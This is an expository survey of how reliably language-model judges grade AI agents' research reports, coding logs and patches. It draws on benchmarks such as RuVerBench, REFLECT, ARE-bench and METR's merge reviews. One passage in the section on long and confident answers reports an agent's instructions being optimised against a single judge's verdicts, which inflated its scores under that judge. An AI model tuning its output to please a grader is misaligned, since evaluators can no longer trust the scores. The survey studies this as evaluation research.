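### Accuracy on research reports and coding logs

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 human verdicts on whether an agent's work meets a given criterion. Of these, 1,615 concern deep research, in which an agent searches the web and writes a long report. The other 843 concern coding, where the judge reads a log of everything the agent wrote and did. The reports average about 7,000 tokens (word fragments) and the logs about 49,000.

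Two groups of people labeled all the criteria separately and agreed on 90.4% of them (a kappa of 0.81). The researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. They then tested 18 models as judges using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of met criteria that the judge passes and the share of unmet criteria that it fails. A judge that passes everything scores 50% on this measure, but its ordinary accuracy on the coding logs would be 83%, because the agents met 698 of the 843 criteria. CoworkerBench's judge agreed with reviewers 92.9% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 84%.

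| Judge | Research reports | Coding logs |
|---|---|---|
| People (average of the two groups) | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |

The best model judges score nearly as well as the human graders, whose scores are inflated because the final labels were developed from their own verdicts. Small models can judge reports nearly as well as large ones but do much worse on the longer logs. Differences of two or three points on coding mean little, since half of each score depends on only 145 unmet criteria.

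A judge's balanced accuracy also determines how much it shrinks the differences between agents, because the shrinkage in the earlier formula depends on t − f, which equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. If GPT-5.4's coding figure held for a whole rubric, a true gap of 10 points between two agents would appear as 7.9 points. With Qwen3.5-9B, it would appear as 4.3 points.

Peng and colleagues read the judges' explanations and found two common mistakes. Some judges accepted partial evidence as full compliance, and some required things that the criterion didn't mention. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, failed a report that described the right filter for copied code because it didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard.

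Whether a judge was too strict or too lenient depended on both the model and the material it graded. On coding logs, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional steps as required, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more likely to overlook a missing step. On reports, GPT-5.4 and Gemini became more lenient, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the strict one. A correction for leniency based on one kind of task could therefore make scores less accurate on another.

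Asking the same judge several times helps only where it is usually right. If a judge has a probability p of giving the correct verdict, a majority of three votes is correct with probability:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Taking the majority of three independent votes raises a judge's chance of grading a criterion correctly from 0.8 to 0.90, but lowers it from 0.3 to 0.22. In a smaller test, GPT-OSS-120B was wrong more often than right on about a fifth of the coding criteria, and a nine-vote majority was wrong on every one of those criteria. Most of the other judges gained at most a few points from voting, nearly all of it from the first three to five votes.

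Many of the coding criteria concern how an agent follows instructions, such as whether it reads a file before editing it. A judge could grade these well and still miss a disconnected penalty term, because spotting one requires understanding the method.

### Which faults judges catch

Ordinary work contains an unknown number of faults, and even careful people miss some. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, therefore added known faults to runs and reports from deep research agents. They had a language model insert one fault into each and leave the rest unchanged. Two people checked that each altered version contained the intended fault and no other major new one. The resulting benchmark, REFLECT, has 472 pairs of original and altered versions.

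In the main test, the judge marked the two versions separately and succeeded only if it gave the original a strictly higher score. The table shows the success rates of four of the 14 judges.

| Inserted fault | Pairs | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: shallow reflection on findings | 40 | 30% | 40% | 15% | 58% |
| Reasoning: searching in circles | 29 | 38% | 41% | 21% | 48% |
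| Reasoning: omitted or invented evidence | 71 | 20% | 34% | 21% | 38% |
| Tool use: wrong tool | 11 | 64% | 91% | 82% | 36% |
| Tool use: wrong inputs or irrelevant results | 67 | 60% | 55% | 49% | 28% |
| Tool use: claims the sources don't support | 54 | 46% | 37% | 52% | 24% |
| Report: incomplete or off topic | 58 | 40% | 40% | 29% | 43% |
| Report: missing, wrong or invented evidence | 83 | 52% | 34% | 37% | 43% |
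| Report: poor writing | 30 | 43% | 37% | 27% | 43% |
| Report: incoherent argument | 29 | 55% | 48% | 48% | 66% |

No judge caught more than 46% of the reasoning faults, 55% of the tool-use faults or 48% of the report faults. Several leading models found the wrong choice of tool easiest to notice, although there were only 11 such pairs. Problems with evidence, which matter a great deal in research, were harder to notice.

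These rates look worse than RuVerBench's partly because the test is harsher. A tie counts as a miss, and a judge marking a long run out of five will often give both versions the same score. Some of the faults are trivial, such as an edit that changed "admits" to "admit", which shouldn't affect the overall mark. But another edit changed "selenate" to "selenite", a different selenium compound, and so made a claim about fertilizer false. The disconnected penalty term is a small but serious fault of this kind. REFLECT is good evidence that an overall mark won't reliably reveal such a fault, but much weaker evidence that the mark is far off.

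Judges did better when they marked a single step of a run, or a single passage of a report:

| Judge and material | Overall mark | Mark for the altered part |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 37.1% | 55.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 24.1% | 55.4% |
| GPT-5.4, reports | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reports | 32.5% | 56.9% |

Overall marks still worked better for shallow reflection and for drifting off topic, which are easier to recognize across a whole run or report.

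The step-level figures probably overstate the benefit in practice. The researchers gave the judge the step they had altered, so it didn't have to find the fault. A real grader has to check every step, and the test doesn't measure how many sound steps the judge would mark down. If it flagged 5% of them, a run of 50 sound steps would produce two or three false alarms.

### Does splitting the grade help?

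PaperBench assumes that many small verdicts give a more accurate grade than one overall impression. A study from RAND, a nonprofit research organization, seems to point the other way. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of having a model grade against a rubric:

- Single rubric: the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score.
- List of items: the judge rules on each item in a separate call, and a program adds up the points.
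- Criteria decomposition: a model turns the rubric into a weighted tree of smaller criteria.
- Metaprompting: a model rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- Prompt optimization: a program called DSPy adjusts the prompt to reduce errors on artificial examples.

The tests used four sets of expert-graded work: school essays, chatbot replies to harmful requests, answers to specialist biology questions, and logs of agents trying to order DNA online. The error is the average distance between the judge's score and the experts', as a share of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, an error of 0.10 means the judge is off by 10 points on average.

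The headline result is that the single rubric reduced the error by 9 to 25 percentage points. However, this compares it with weaker judge models that also used a single rubric, so it mainly shows the benefit of a better model. To see the effect of splitting, the same model has to grade both ways:

| Material | How the grade was split | GPT-4.1: single | GPT-4.1: split | Claude 3.5 Haiku: single | Claude 3.5 Haiku: split |
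|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | Model-written tree | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.180 |
| Harmful requests | Model-written tree | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.133 | 0.387 |
| Biology answers | Experts' list of items | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.263 | 0.155 |
| DNA orders | List of items | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.060 | 0.081 |

The single rubric usually does better here too. But on the biology questions, where experts had written a list of up to 22 items for each answer, grading item by item reduced the error for all three smaller judges and slightly raised it for the two larger ones. The samples are small, and most of these differences could be due to chance.

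The model-written trees did worst on harmful requests, possibly because the original rubric has rules that override everything else. It gives no credit to a reply that is harmful but doesn't do what the user asked, whereas a weighted sum can still award points for the harm.

The more elaborate methods were also inconsistent. Metaprompting made almost no difference to GPT-4.1's error on essays but more than quadrupled it on harmful requests, from 0.098 to 0.436. Dev and colleagues suspect that the optimized prompts fitted the artificial examples too closely.

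RAND's results don't really conflict with REFLECT's, because the two studies divide the grading task differently. REFLECT gives the judge one step of the work at a time and tests whether it detects a fault. RAND splits the rubric but gives the judge the whole answer, then tests whether the total score matches an expert's. A judge could match the expert's total and still miss particular faults, because its errors may cancel out. RAND also used older judges and left out models that reason before answering.

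A test on part of RuVerBench comes closer to PaperBench's situation. Peng and colleagues kept the graded work and the human-written criteria the same and changed only how many criteria the judge considered in each call. On reports, the effects were mixed and mostly small. On the long coding logs, every judge did worse when it considered four or five criteria at once, and GLM-5.1 lost 35 points with five. The exact losses are uncertain because this part of the benchmark probably contains only about 30 unmet coding criteria, but such a consistent drop is hard to dismiss.

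Grading each rubric item separately therefore seems most useful when experts have written specific criteria and the evidence is scattered through a long piece of work, as in PaperBench. It is riskier to have a model break up a rubric designed for an overall mark. The DNA logs are an exception to this pattern, because item-by-item grading more than doubled GPT-4.1's error on them even though they are long, but they cover only six tasks.

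Dev and colleagues recommend a single rubric as the default, and suggest trying a list of separate items when there are many criteria or the judge is a small model. Separate verdicts are useful to a researcher who wants to repair an agent's code, even if their total is no more accurate than the single rubric's score.

### Met, partly met or not met

A judge can also give partial credit within a criterion. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 303 deep research reports, using 2,593 human-written criteria. Three models judged each criterion as met, partly met (for half credit) or not met, and the paper compared their verdicts with those of nine experts.

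Agreement, measured by macro F1, was 0.53 to 0.57 with three levels and 0.72 to 0.76 with two. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict.

Part of this improvement is automatic, because Sharma and colleagues got the two-level results by counting every "partly met" as "not met", which removed any disagreement between the judge and the expert over those two verdicts. Agreement by chance is also more likely with two options, but that doesn't explain the gap. If all verdicts were equally common, random guessing would score 0.33 with three levels and 0.50 with two. The best judge's score would then be 35% of the way from chance to perfect agreement with three levels, and 52% of the way with two.

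Half credit raised the three research systems' scores by six to eight points but left their ranking unchanged. This supports PaperBench's use of binary verdicts. A "partly met" verdict could still help someone repairing the work if the judge explains what is missing.

### Weights, scales and panels of judges

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, describe software for building rubric graders that makes such choices explicit. A criterion can have two levels, an ordered scale or a set of unordered categories. Its weight can be negative, so that a serious fault costs points:

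score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …) / (sum of the positive weights)

Here v is the verdict's value, from 0 to 1, and the software keeps the final score within the same range. If a report meets two criteria with weights of 3 and 2 but also triggers a penalty of 2 for a false claim, it scores (3 + 2 − 2) / 5, or 60%. PaperBench's weighted average has no such penalties, so a false claim can lower an attempt's score only by making it fail criteria.

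The judge can also mark a criterion as impossible to assess. By default, the software leaves that criterion out of the calculation, which gives a higher score than counting it as a failure. PaperBench's judge, by contrast, has to fail anything it can't find.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested how several grading settings affected agreement with reference labels on 80 artificial chatbot conversations. The choice of judge mattered most. Gemini 3 Flash matched the labels 60.4% of the time, GPT-5.4-nano 51.0% and Llama-3.1-8B 19.4%. Repeated votes by the same model added at most 1.1 points for Gemini and made GPT-5.4-nano slightly worse. A panel of all three models scored 57.1%, below Gemini alone, presumably because the two weaker models could outvote it. Rao and Callison-Burch tested each setup only once, so small differences may be noise.

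A panel of equally strong judges might do better. If three judges were each right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 97% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, but on RuVerBench, any two of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 shared, on average, only 16% of their errors on reports and 21% on coding logs.

Here too, the judge disagreed with the reference labels more often on finer scales. Gemini 3 Flash matched the label exactly 87% of the time on the one two-level criterion and 38% to 58% of the time on the four ordered scales, although it was usually within one step. Examples may help a little. Giving the judge five graded answers raised its accuracy in grading a college chemistry exam from 78.0% to 80.7%. None of these experiments isolates the effect of weighting. RAND tuned the weights of its model-written trees, but on artificial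 examples, and the trees still did no better than a single rubric.

### Grading answers about AI research

In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash graded three systems' answers to 65 AI research questions, using 931 criteria written by experienced AI researchers.

| System | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 69.2% | 81.0% | 11.8 |
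| OpenAI DeepResearch | 62.0% | 77.1% | 15.1 |
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 57.9% | 61.8% | 3.9 |

The two judges ranked the systems in the same order but gave quite different scores. They agreed on 78.5% of individual verdicts (a kappa of 0.53). They disagreed about twice as often on criteria that call for critical analysis (28%) as on those about listing items or depth of detail (14% to 15%). The test included no human verdicts, so it can't show which judge was right.

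The table also gives a rough check on whether judges favor their own model family. The Gemini judge gave Gemini's answers higher scores than Claude did, but the gap was even larger for OpenAI's answers. That pattern doesn't fit a strong bias toward its own family, though a fair test would also need human grades.

JudgeEval remains the closest test of language models as graders of machine learning code. Scale Labs studied rubrics for software patches and found that writing the rubric requires a leading model, but a lightweight model can then grade with it nearly as well as a leading one. That may not hold for full research attempts, because small judges did much worse than larger ones on RuVerBench's long logs.

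### Long and confident answers

Longer reports tended to score higher in Sharma and colleagues' study, with correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28 for two of the three systems. This could be a bias toward length, or longer reports may cover more of what the rubric requires. Sharma and colleagues point out that separating the two explanations would require changing a report's length without changing its content.

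Judges may fail to detect padding. In Rao and Callison-Burch's chatbot test, Gemini 3 Flash identified 70% of the replies that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. Overall, it scored replies 0.17 too high on a scale from 0 to 1.

The evidence on whether judges favor confident writing is indirect. Wang and colleagues inserted falsehoods into reports while keeping the writing fluent, and judges missed many of them. This shows that judges can misgrade fluent reports, but not that they prefer a confident tone.

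An agent can also learn to suit a particular judge. Rao and Callison-Burch had a small model write peer reviews of ten papers and used Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts to improve the model's instructions. Under the same judge, the small model's score rose from 0.47 to 0.85, compared with 0.82 when it used instructions written by experts. When GPT-5.4-mini graded a new set of reviews, those written with the improved instructions scored 0.74 and those written with the experts' instructions scored 0.78. Scores improved under both judges, but the lead over the experts' instructions may have been due to chance or to how one judge grades.

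### Errors of the judge and faults in the rubric

Unclear rubrics can also cause wrong grades. Before building RuVerBench, Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original criteria because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify. One required "the most up-to-date" information without giving a date. The benchmark therefore measures judges' accuracy on cleaned-up rubrics, and the same judges would probably do worse on the originals.

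Sharma and colleagues show that the wording of a rubric can strongly affect how well a language model's grades agree with those of experts. Adding short examples to the criteria raised agreement by one to three points on two-level verdicts. When a language model expanded and rephrased the criteria, agreement fell by about 20 points. The judges and reports were the same, so the loss came from the rubric. This suggests caution about using language models to save effort when writing rubrics for new papers.

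Comparing human graders can help distinguish unclear criteria from mistakes by the judge. If two experts understand the work but disagree about whether it meets a criterion, the criterion's wording probably needs fixing. If the experts agree with each other but not with the judge, the judge is probably wrong.

Given the criterion "the code implements the penalty term," one expert might pass the earlier example with the misplaced call because the penalty is there and the formula is correct, while another might fail it because the penalty has no effect on training, and a judge can't match both. The criterion "the penalty changes how the network's weights update" leaves much less room for disagreement, and a judge that passes the broken code on it has made a mistake. A researcher can also check this criterion without a judge, by training briefly with and without the penalty from the same starting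 point and comparing the weights.

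## ARE-bench and the gap between most items passed and all items passed

Even if a judge grades every criterion correctly, a benchmark's designers still have to decide how to combine the grades. PaperBench takes a weighted average. Another option is to count an attempt as a success only if it meets every criterion. ARE-bench, which Lin and colleagues released in November 2026, reports both figures, which give very different impressions of the same work.

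### Requests from unfinished projects

Each task in ARE-bench is a single request from the middle of someone's project, which is closer to how researchers use agents from day to day than the self-contained assignments in PaperBench and MLE-bench. Lin and colleagues collected recordings of researchers' own sessions with AI agents and picked 75 requests from them.

For each request, ARE-bench recreates the workspace by replaying the recorded file changes up to that moment, without tidying anything. The agent starts with 41 files on average, including unfinished code, outdated drafts and failed attempts. It doesn't see the earlier conversation, but it gets a summary of the earlier requests that still apply, about ten per task. Time limits range from 30 minutes to 48 hours, and 67 of the 75 tasks need no GPU.

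The projects go beyond machine learning. In one task, the agent revises a review article about cuproptosis, a form of cell death caused by excess copper. A good score therefore reflects some skills that a benchmark like RE-Bench doesn't test.

The requests are also harder than a random sample. Lin and colleagues kept only work of medium or high difficulty and usually looked for requests near the middle of a session. In a test on 30 tasks, GLM-5.3 met 91.6% of the items on tasks near the midpoint, compared with 95.9% on slightly earlier tasks and 97.7% on slightly later ones. Agents may do better on everyday requests than their ARE-bench scores suggest.

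### Items that accept any valid solution

The 75 tasks have 1,173 yes/no items, an average of 15.6 per task. The benchmark's makers based them on what the researcher wanted rather than what the original agent produced, because later turns in the session often showed that the agent had fallen short. Each item checks one deliverable or condition and does not prescribe a method. In a task about repairing a slow training run, for example, one item requires a substantial speedup but sets no target. Another accepts any mathematically equivalent form of the loss function, but not a different loss that merely gets training moving.

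The researcher's later feedback often revealed unstated requirements that they had held all along. Lin and colleagues wrote items for these requirements only if a competent researcher could have inferred them at the time of the request. They left out personal preferences and new requests that the researcher added later.

The agent's instructions include the items that the researcher stated but leave out the inferred ones, so that the instructions don't become a checklist. In the training-repair task, only two of the 20 items are stated. The agent has to work out the rest from the paper it is reproducing, earlier decisions and ordinary research practice.

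This is realistic, but it makes the scores depend on the makers' view of what a competent researcher would infer. Before release, the makers ran an agent on each task, and the task's author checked every item the agent failed. If a failure came from an unclear instruction or a bad item, they revised the task and ran it again. They also checked that the judge gave almost no credit to an empty submission and scored a convincing fake clearly below real attempts.

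### Two rates from the same verdicts

Lin and colleagues took their two measures from *OctoBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well coding agents follow instructions. The item pass rate is the average share of a task's items that an attempt meets. The all-pass rate is the share of tasks on which it meets every item. If there are N tasks, and an attempt at task i meets mᵢ of its Kᵢ items:

item pass rate = (m₁/K₁ + m₂/K₂ + … ) / N

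all-pass rate = (number of tasks where mᵢ = Kᵢ) / N

Both leave out conditional items whose condition never arose.

Each of seven models attempted every task three times, for 225 runs per model. GLM-5.3 judged nearly all of the runs, one item at a time. The last column of the table is a calculation explained below.

| Model | Item pass rate | All-pass rate | All-pass rate if failures were independent |
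|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 92.7% | 66.2% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.2% | 56.9% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 89.3% | 39.6% | 17% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 85.5% | 37.8% | 9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 86.7% | 30.7% | 11% |
| Kimi-K3 | 85.3% | 28.0% | 8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.7% | 25.8% | 3% |

Item pass rates span only 13 points, and even the weakest model passes about four in five items. All-pass rates span 40 points, and only two models pass every item on more than half of the requests.

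Qwen3.8-Max completes more tasks, but GLM-5.3-Flash meets more items on average. This can happen when one agent's failures are concentrated in fewer tasks. Suppose two agents each attempt two tasks with ten items each. One passes 10 items on the first task and 6 on the second, for an item pass rate of 80% and an all-pass rate of 50%. The other passes 9 on each, for an item pass rate of 90% and an all-pass rate of zero.

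The reversal may be due to chance, though. GLM-5.3-Flash's all-pass rate had a standard deviation of seven points across its three rounds, about as large as the gap between the two models.

The differences in the table may also partly reflect software, because GPT-6.1-Sol ran in OpenAI's Codex and the other models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. The table also doesn't show the best that any model could do in late 2026, because Lin and colleagues did not test OpenAI's more expensive GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, GPT-6.1-Sol nearly matches Astra.

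### Near misses and bad failures

If every item had the same independent chance of failing, GPT-6.1-Sol would pass every item on an average task with probability 0.927^15.6, or about 31%. Its actual all-pass rate is 66%, so its failures must cluster in certain runs. Some tasks are harder than others, and one mistake can fail several items. Differences in checklist length also raise the all-pass rate, because short checklists are easier to complete, but only slightly. If half the tasks had 8 items and half had 23, the expected rate would be 36%.

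GPT-6.1-Sol met every item in 149 of its 225 runs. It missed one or two items in 47 runs, which is 62% of its failures, and three or more in the other 29. Assuming checklists of typical length, those 29 runs must have missed roughly 40% of their items for the average to be 92.7%.

Across the seven models, 53% to 72% of failed runs missed only one or two items. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest share, with 98 of its 136 failed runs. If a run could miss up to two items and still pass, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would pass 83% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 87%, and the gap between them would shrink from 27 percentage points to four.

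Failures cluster less on some other benchmarks. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard*, tested their own agent on 40 research tasks in AI and language processing. It met 416 of 507 items (82.1%) but completed only four tasks (10%). With an average of 12.7 items per task, it would have completed about 8% of tasks if failures were independent. The two figures are close probably because the agent missed similar items on many tasks. It left out repeated runs or statistical tests on 16 tasks, and ablations or similar analyses on eight. Some failures did cause others within the same task, as when the agent couldn't obtain a dataset and then failed the items that depended on it.

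*EXP-Bench*, an earlier set of 461 tasks from AI research papers, also showed a wide gap between the two kinds of score. Leading agents scored 20% to 35% on individual aspects such as design or implementation, but only 0.5% of their experiments were complete and ran.

The length of the checklist also affects comparisons within ARE-bench. Lin and colleagues report all-pass rates for seven stages of research, each counting only the items in that stage. The last column below shows the item pass rate that would produce each all-pass rate if failures were independent. These figures are rough because failures are not independent.

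| Stage | Items per task | Average all-pass rate | Implied item pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and environment | 2.3 | 86% | 94% |
| Survey | 4.3 | 78% | 94% |
| Code | 6.8 | 71% | 95% |
| Analysis | 2.7 | 71% | 88% |
| Writing | 8.6 | 62% | 95% |
| Design | 6.5 | 59% | 92% |
| Execution | 5.2 | 57% | 90% |

Preparing data and environments looks much easier than writing, but most of that difference could come from having fewer items to fail. Running experiments still looks hard after adjusting for the number of items. Analysis looks hardest, although its all-pass rate is the same as code's.

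### A repair that changed the method

The training-repair task shows what a few missed items can mean. A researcher was reproducing CylindFormer, a method that matches photographs to a three-dimensional scene to find the camera's position. One part of the training loss was stuck at zero, and each training step took about 28 seconds. The researcher asked the agent to repair and continue the training while keeping to the paper's method.

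The two attempts introduced earlier, which met 20 and 16 of the 20 items, both got training running again. The second failed these four:

| What the paper's method requires | What the second attempt did |
|---|---|
| Projected coordinates that match the grid of image features | Used mismatched coordinates, which pushed some samples to the edge of the grid |
| Separate overlap tests in two and three dimensions to label matching pairs | Used a single ratio instead of both tests |
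| A coarse matching loss based on the distance between features | Squared the distance, kept the old thresholds and changed the weights |
| A fine matching loss in its standard form | Reused the changed distance and weights |

Squaring the distance changes what the loss penalizes. The original loss stops pulling matching features together once their distance falls below 0.1, and stops pushing mismatched features apart once their distance exceeds 1.4. With squared distances, the same settings correspond to distances of 0.32 and 1.18, so the model can leave matching features about three times as far apart without a penalty. The code still runs without crashing, and the change doesn't show up in the log.

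The last two failures have the same cause, so the four failed items reflect about three separate mistakes. Lin and colleagues did not measure how the changes affected the final matching accuracy, so the altered method might work as well as the original. But the researcher wanted to reproduce a paper, and results from a different method can't show whether the paper's method works.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made a similar mistake in one of its attempts at this task. The paper calls for a component named KPConv, which combines information from neighboring points. The agent's code had a component with that name, but it processed each point alone. A judge that looked only for the right name would have passed it.

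### Requirements that the request doesn't repeat

The researcher's request didn't list the distance formula or the overlap tests because they were already in the paper. To see how much such requirements matter, Lin and colleagues grouped the checklist items by source and recalculated the all-pass rate using only some of the items, without rerunning the agents or the judge.

The first column of the table covers the requested deliverables and general professional standards. The second adds earlier decisions and requirements found in the project's files. The third adds a few requirements that emerged in later rework but could have been inferred by the agent.

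| Model | Deliverables and general standards | Plus earlier decisions and project files | Full checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.3% | 40.0% | 39.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 69.3% | 31.6% | 30.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 69.8% | 28.4% | 28.0% |

Part of the fall is automatic, since adding items to an all-pass rule can only lower the score. A better comparison is how often each model meets the added requirements once it has met the basic ones. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did so in 90 of 156 runs (58%) and Kimi-K3 in 64 of 157 (41%). A test limited to the basic items would have ranked the two models as equals. But the three models in this comparison were chosen because they looked alike on the basic items, so the result shows that a simpler test can hide such differences but doesn't show that it usually does.

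Depending on the model, 86% to 93% of failed runs contained at least one correctness error, not just omissions. This matters for reuse because researchers can usually see that a file is missing but take longer to find a wrong formula in an existing file.

An agent can do well on a numerical target and still make such errors. *REE* (Xuan, 2026) gave agents up to 12 hours to improve a working solution to each of 100 scientific problems. Claude Opus 5.5 beat an established expert solution on 86% of the problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 81%. Their all-pass rates on ARE-bench are much lower, at 57% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 66% for GPT-6.1 Sol, which reverses their order. The two benchmarks' percentages measure different things, so the gap between them isn't meaningful. But ARE-bench requires an agent to respect decisions scattered through an unfinished project, which an agent doesn't have to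 do to improve a metric.

### Changing the judge

Lin and colleagues had small models from DeepSeek and Qwen grade the same work to test how much the results depend on the judge. They compared 9,874 pairs of verdicts from a subset of the tasks.

| | Qwen judge passes | Qwen judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek judge passes | 8,043 | 67 |
| DeepSeek judge fails | 648 | 1,116 |

The judges agreed on 92.8% of the items, with a kappa of 0.72. Of their 715 disagreements, 648 were items that the DeepSeek judge failed and the Qwen judge passed. The Qwen judge passed 88.0% of all items and the DeepSeek judge 82.1%. This difference of about six points comes entirely from the choice of judge and is nearly half the gap in item pass rates between the best and worst of the seven models.

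The judges agreed much less about failures. Both failed only 1,116 (61%) of the 1,831 items that at least one of them failed. The all-pass rate is especially sensitive to this disagreement because one failed item fails the whole run. A judge that had an independent 1% chance of wrongly failing each met item would reject about 15% of perfect attempts at a task with an average number of items.

The ranking of the models was much more stable. On 20 tasks with results from all three judges, GPT-6.1-Sol came first every time. The rank correlation between the DeepSeek and Qwen judges was 0.964, which for seven models means that one pair of neighbors swapped places. No two judges differed by more than two such swaps. These rankings use the item pass rate, and their average correlation was 0.95. The all-pass rankings were slightly less consistent, with an average correlation of 0.90.

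Agreement between judges doesn't show that they are right, since they may make the same mistakes. Lin and colleagues had no independent human labels for these verdicts and name collecting them as the next step. Without those labels, it isn't clear whether the Qwen judge is too lenient, the DeepSeek judge is too strict, or both. ARE-bench is better evidence about which model does best than about how often any model fully satisfies a request.

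### Should one missed item count as failure?

The case for the strict rule is that a researcher wants the whole request done and has no hidden checklist, so finding even one missed item takes a full review. Errors can also build up over a long project. If an agent had an independent 66.2% chance of fully meeting each of five requests in a row, it would get all five right only 13% of the time. A researcher would catch some errors along the way, but that takes time.

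Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, warn that a high average can hide one fatal violation, so they report separately whether a run has any violations. But they also describe a task where the official result did not distinguish between runs that met three, five and nine of nine requirements, because all three failed.

The third of those runs also shows that a perfect checklist doesn't guarantee a good result. Its log supported all nine items, but the benchmark's own test rejected the saved file. Across 4,455 runs, having no violations matched the official result only 66% of the time. Qin and colleagues' judge reads only the log, so it can miss problems in the final files. ARE-bench's judge should catch more of these because it reads the files themselves, but it still checks only what the checklist covers.

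Human ratings don't clearly establish how far a run got either. Five annotators who rated overall progress agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement). Judging only from the logs, they gave officially failed runs an average of 7.9 out of 10, not far below the 8.9 they gave successful ones.

One objection to the strict rule is that many missed items are minor. If an agent has written working code but run an experiment only once, a researcher may only need to rerun it with different random seeds. Results under the strict rule also depend on how the benchmark's makers divide the work into items. A longer checklist gives an agent more chances to fail, even if the work and the expected standard stay the same.

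Neither the item pass rate nor the all-items pass rate distinguishes a missed item that ruins the result from one that takes a minute to fix. On a checklist of 20 equally weighted items, either a missing index line or a wrong loss function lowers an otherwise perfect run's item pass rate to 95% and makes the run fail the all-items standard. Weights like PaperBench's would reflect the difference in importance but not in repair time, which researchers have to measure by watching people make the repairs.

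The time a repair takes also depends on when someone notices the problem. In one ARE-bench task, an agent adapted a document-search system so that several datasets shared one index folder. Giving each dataset its own folder might take a few minutes on the day the agent delivers the code. If the researcher notices the problem only after a month of experiments, the code change is just as small, but the researcher may have to rerun all the experiments.

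## What human reviewers would accept or repair

The most direct evidence on whether people can use an agent's work comes from software maintenance, not machine learning research. Open-source projects already have a standard for usable work, which is whether the project's maintainers decide to merge a proposed code change, called a patch, into the official version. In two studies, METR compared automated test results with human judgments of this kind.

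### Working code that wasn't ready to merge

For METR's *Research Update* (August 2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two large projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis. The projects' developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to resolve each issue. METR scored the agent's code with the developers' tests, which the agent never saw. It excluded runs in which the agent found the human solution online.

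The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its attempts, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed one patch for each of 15 issues and judged that none was ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests.

| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
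| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Every patch had at least three of these five problems. A merge decision resembles ARE-bench's all-pass rule because one serious problem is enough to reject a patch. Outside core functionality, the patches that passed had nearly as many problems as those that failed, although four patches are too few for a close comparison.

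Both projects are mature, with hundreds of contributors and strict standards. A researcher who wants to run an experiment once, however, may not care about missing documentation or untidy formatting. The first row matters most to that researcher, and the tests were a fairly good guide to it.

### Estimating the time saved

A rejected patch can still be worth having if it is quick to fix. The value of an agent's draft to someone who takes it over is the time saved by reuse:

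time saved by reuse = time from scratch − (time to review + time to repair)

METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes per patch to make all 15 patches mergeable, and 26 minutes per patch for the four that had passed the tests. This implies an average of (15 × 42 − 4 × 26) / 11, or about 48 minutes, for the 11 that had failed.

| Patches | Time from scratch | Estimated repair | Time saved before review |
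|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests (4) | 78 minutes | 26 minutes | 52 minutes |
| Failed the tests (11) | 78 minutes | 48 minutes | 30 minutes |
| All 15 | 78 minutes | 42 minutes | 36 minutes |

Patches that get a zero under pass/fail scoring might still save time if a person can review them in less than half an hour.

Two of METR's examples show that a patch that fails tests can take less time to fix than one whose code works. In Hypothesis, the agent added support for a new kind of type definition but ignored any custom settings a user had made for it. The patch failed two tests, and METR estimated 20 minutes to fix it. In stdlib-js, the agent wrote a function that applies an operation to each element of an array. The function worked, but the patch lacked adequate tests and documentation, and METR estimated 30 minutes to fix it.

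These estimates are very rough, as METR stresses. They cover only 15 patches, and nobody made the repairs. METR's staff made the estimates, rather than the developers who had resolved the issues, and they compared each patch with the finished human version. Someone doing a real repair would have to find the faults without that version.

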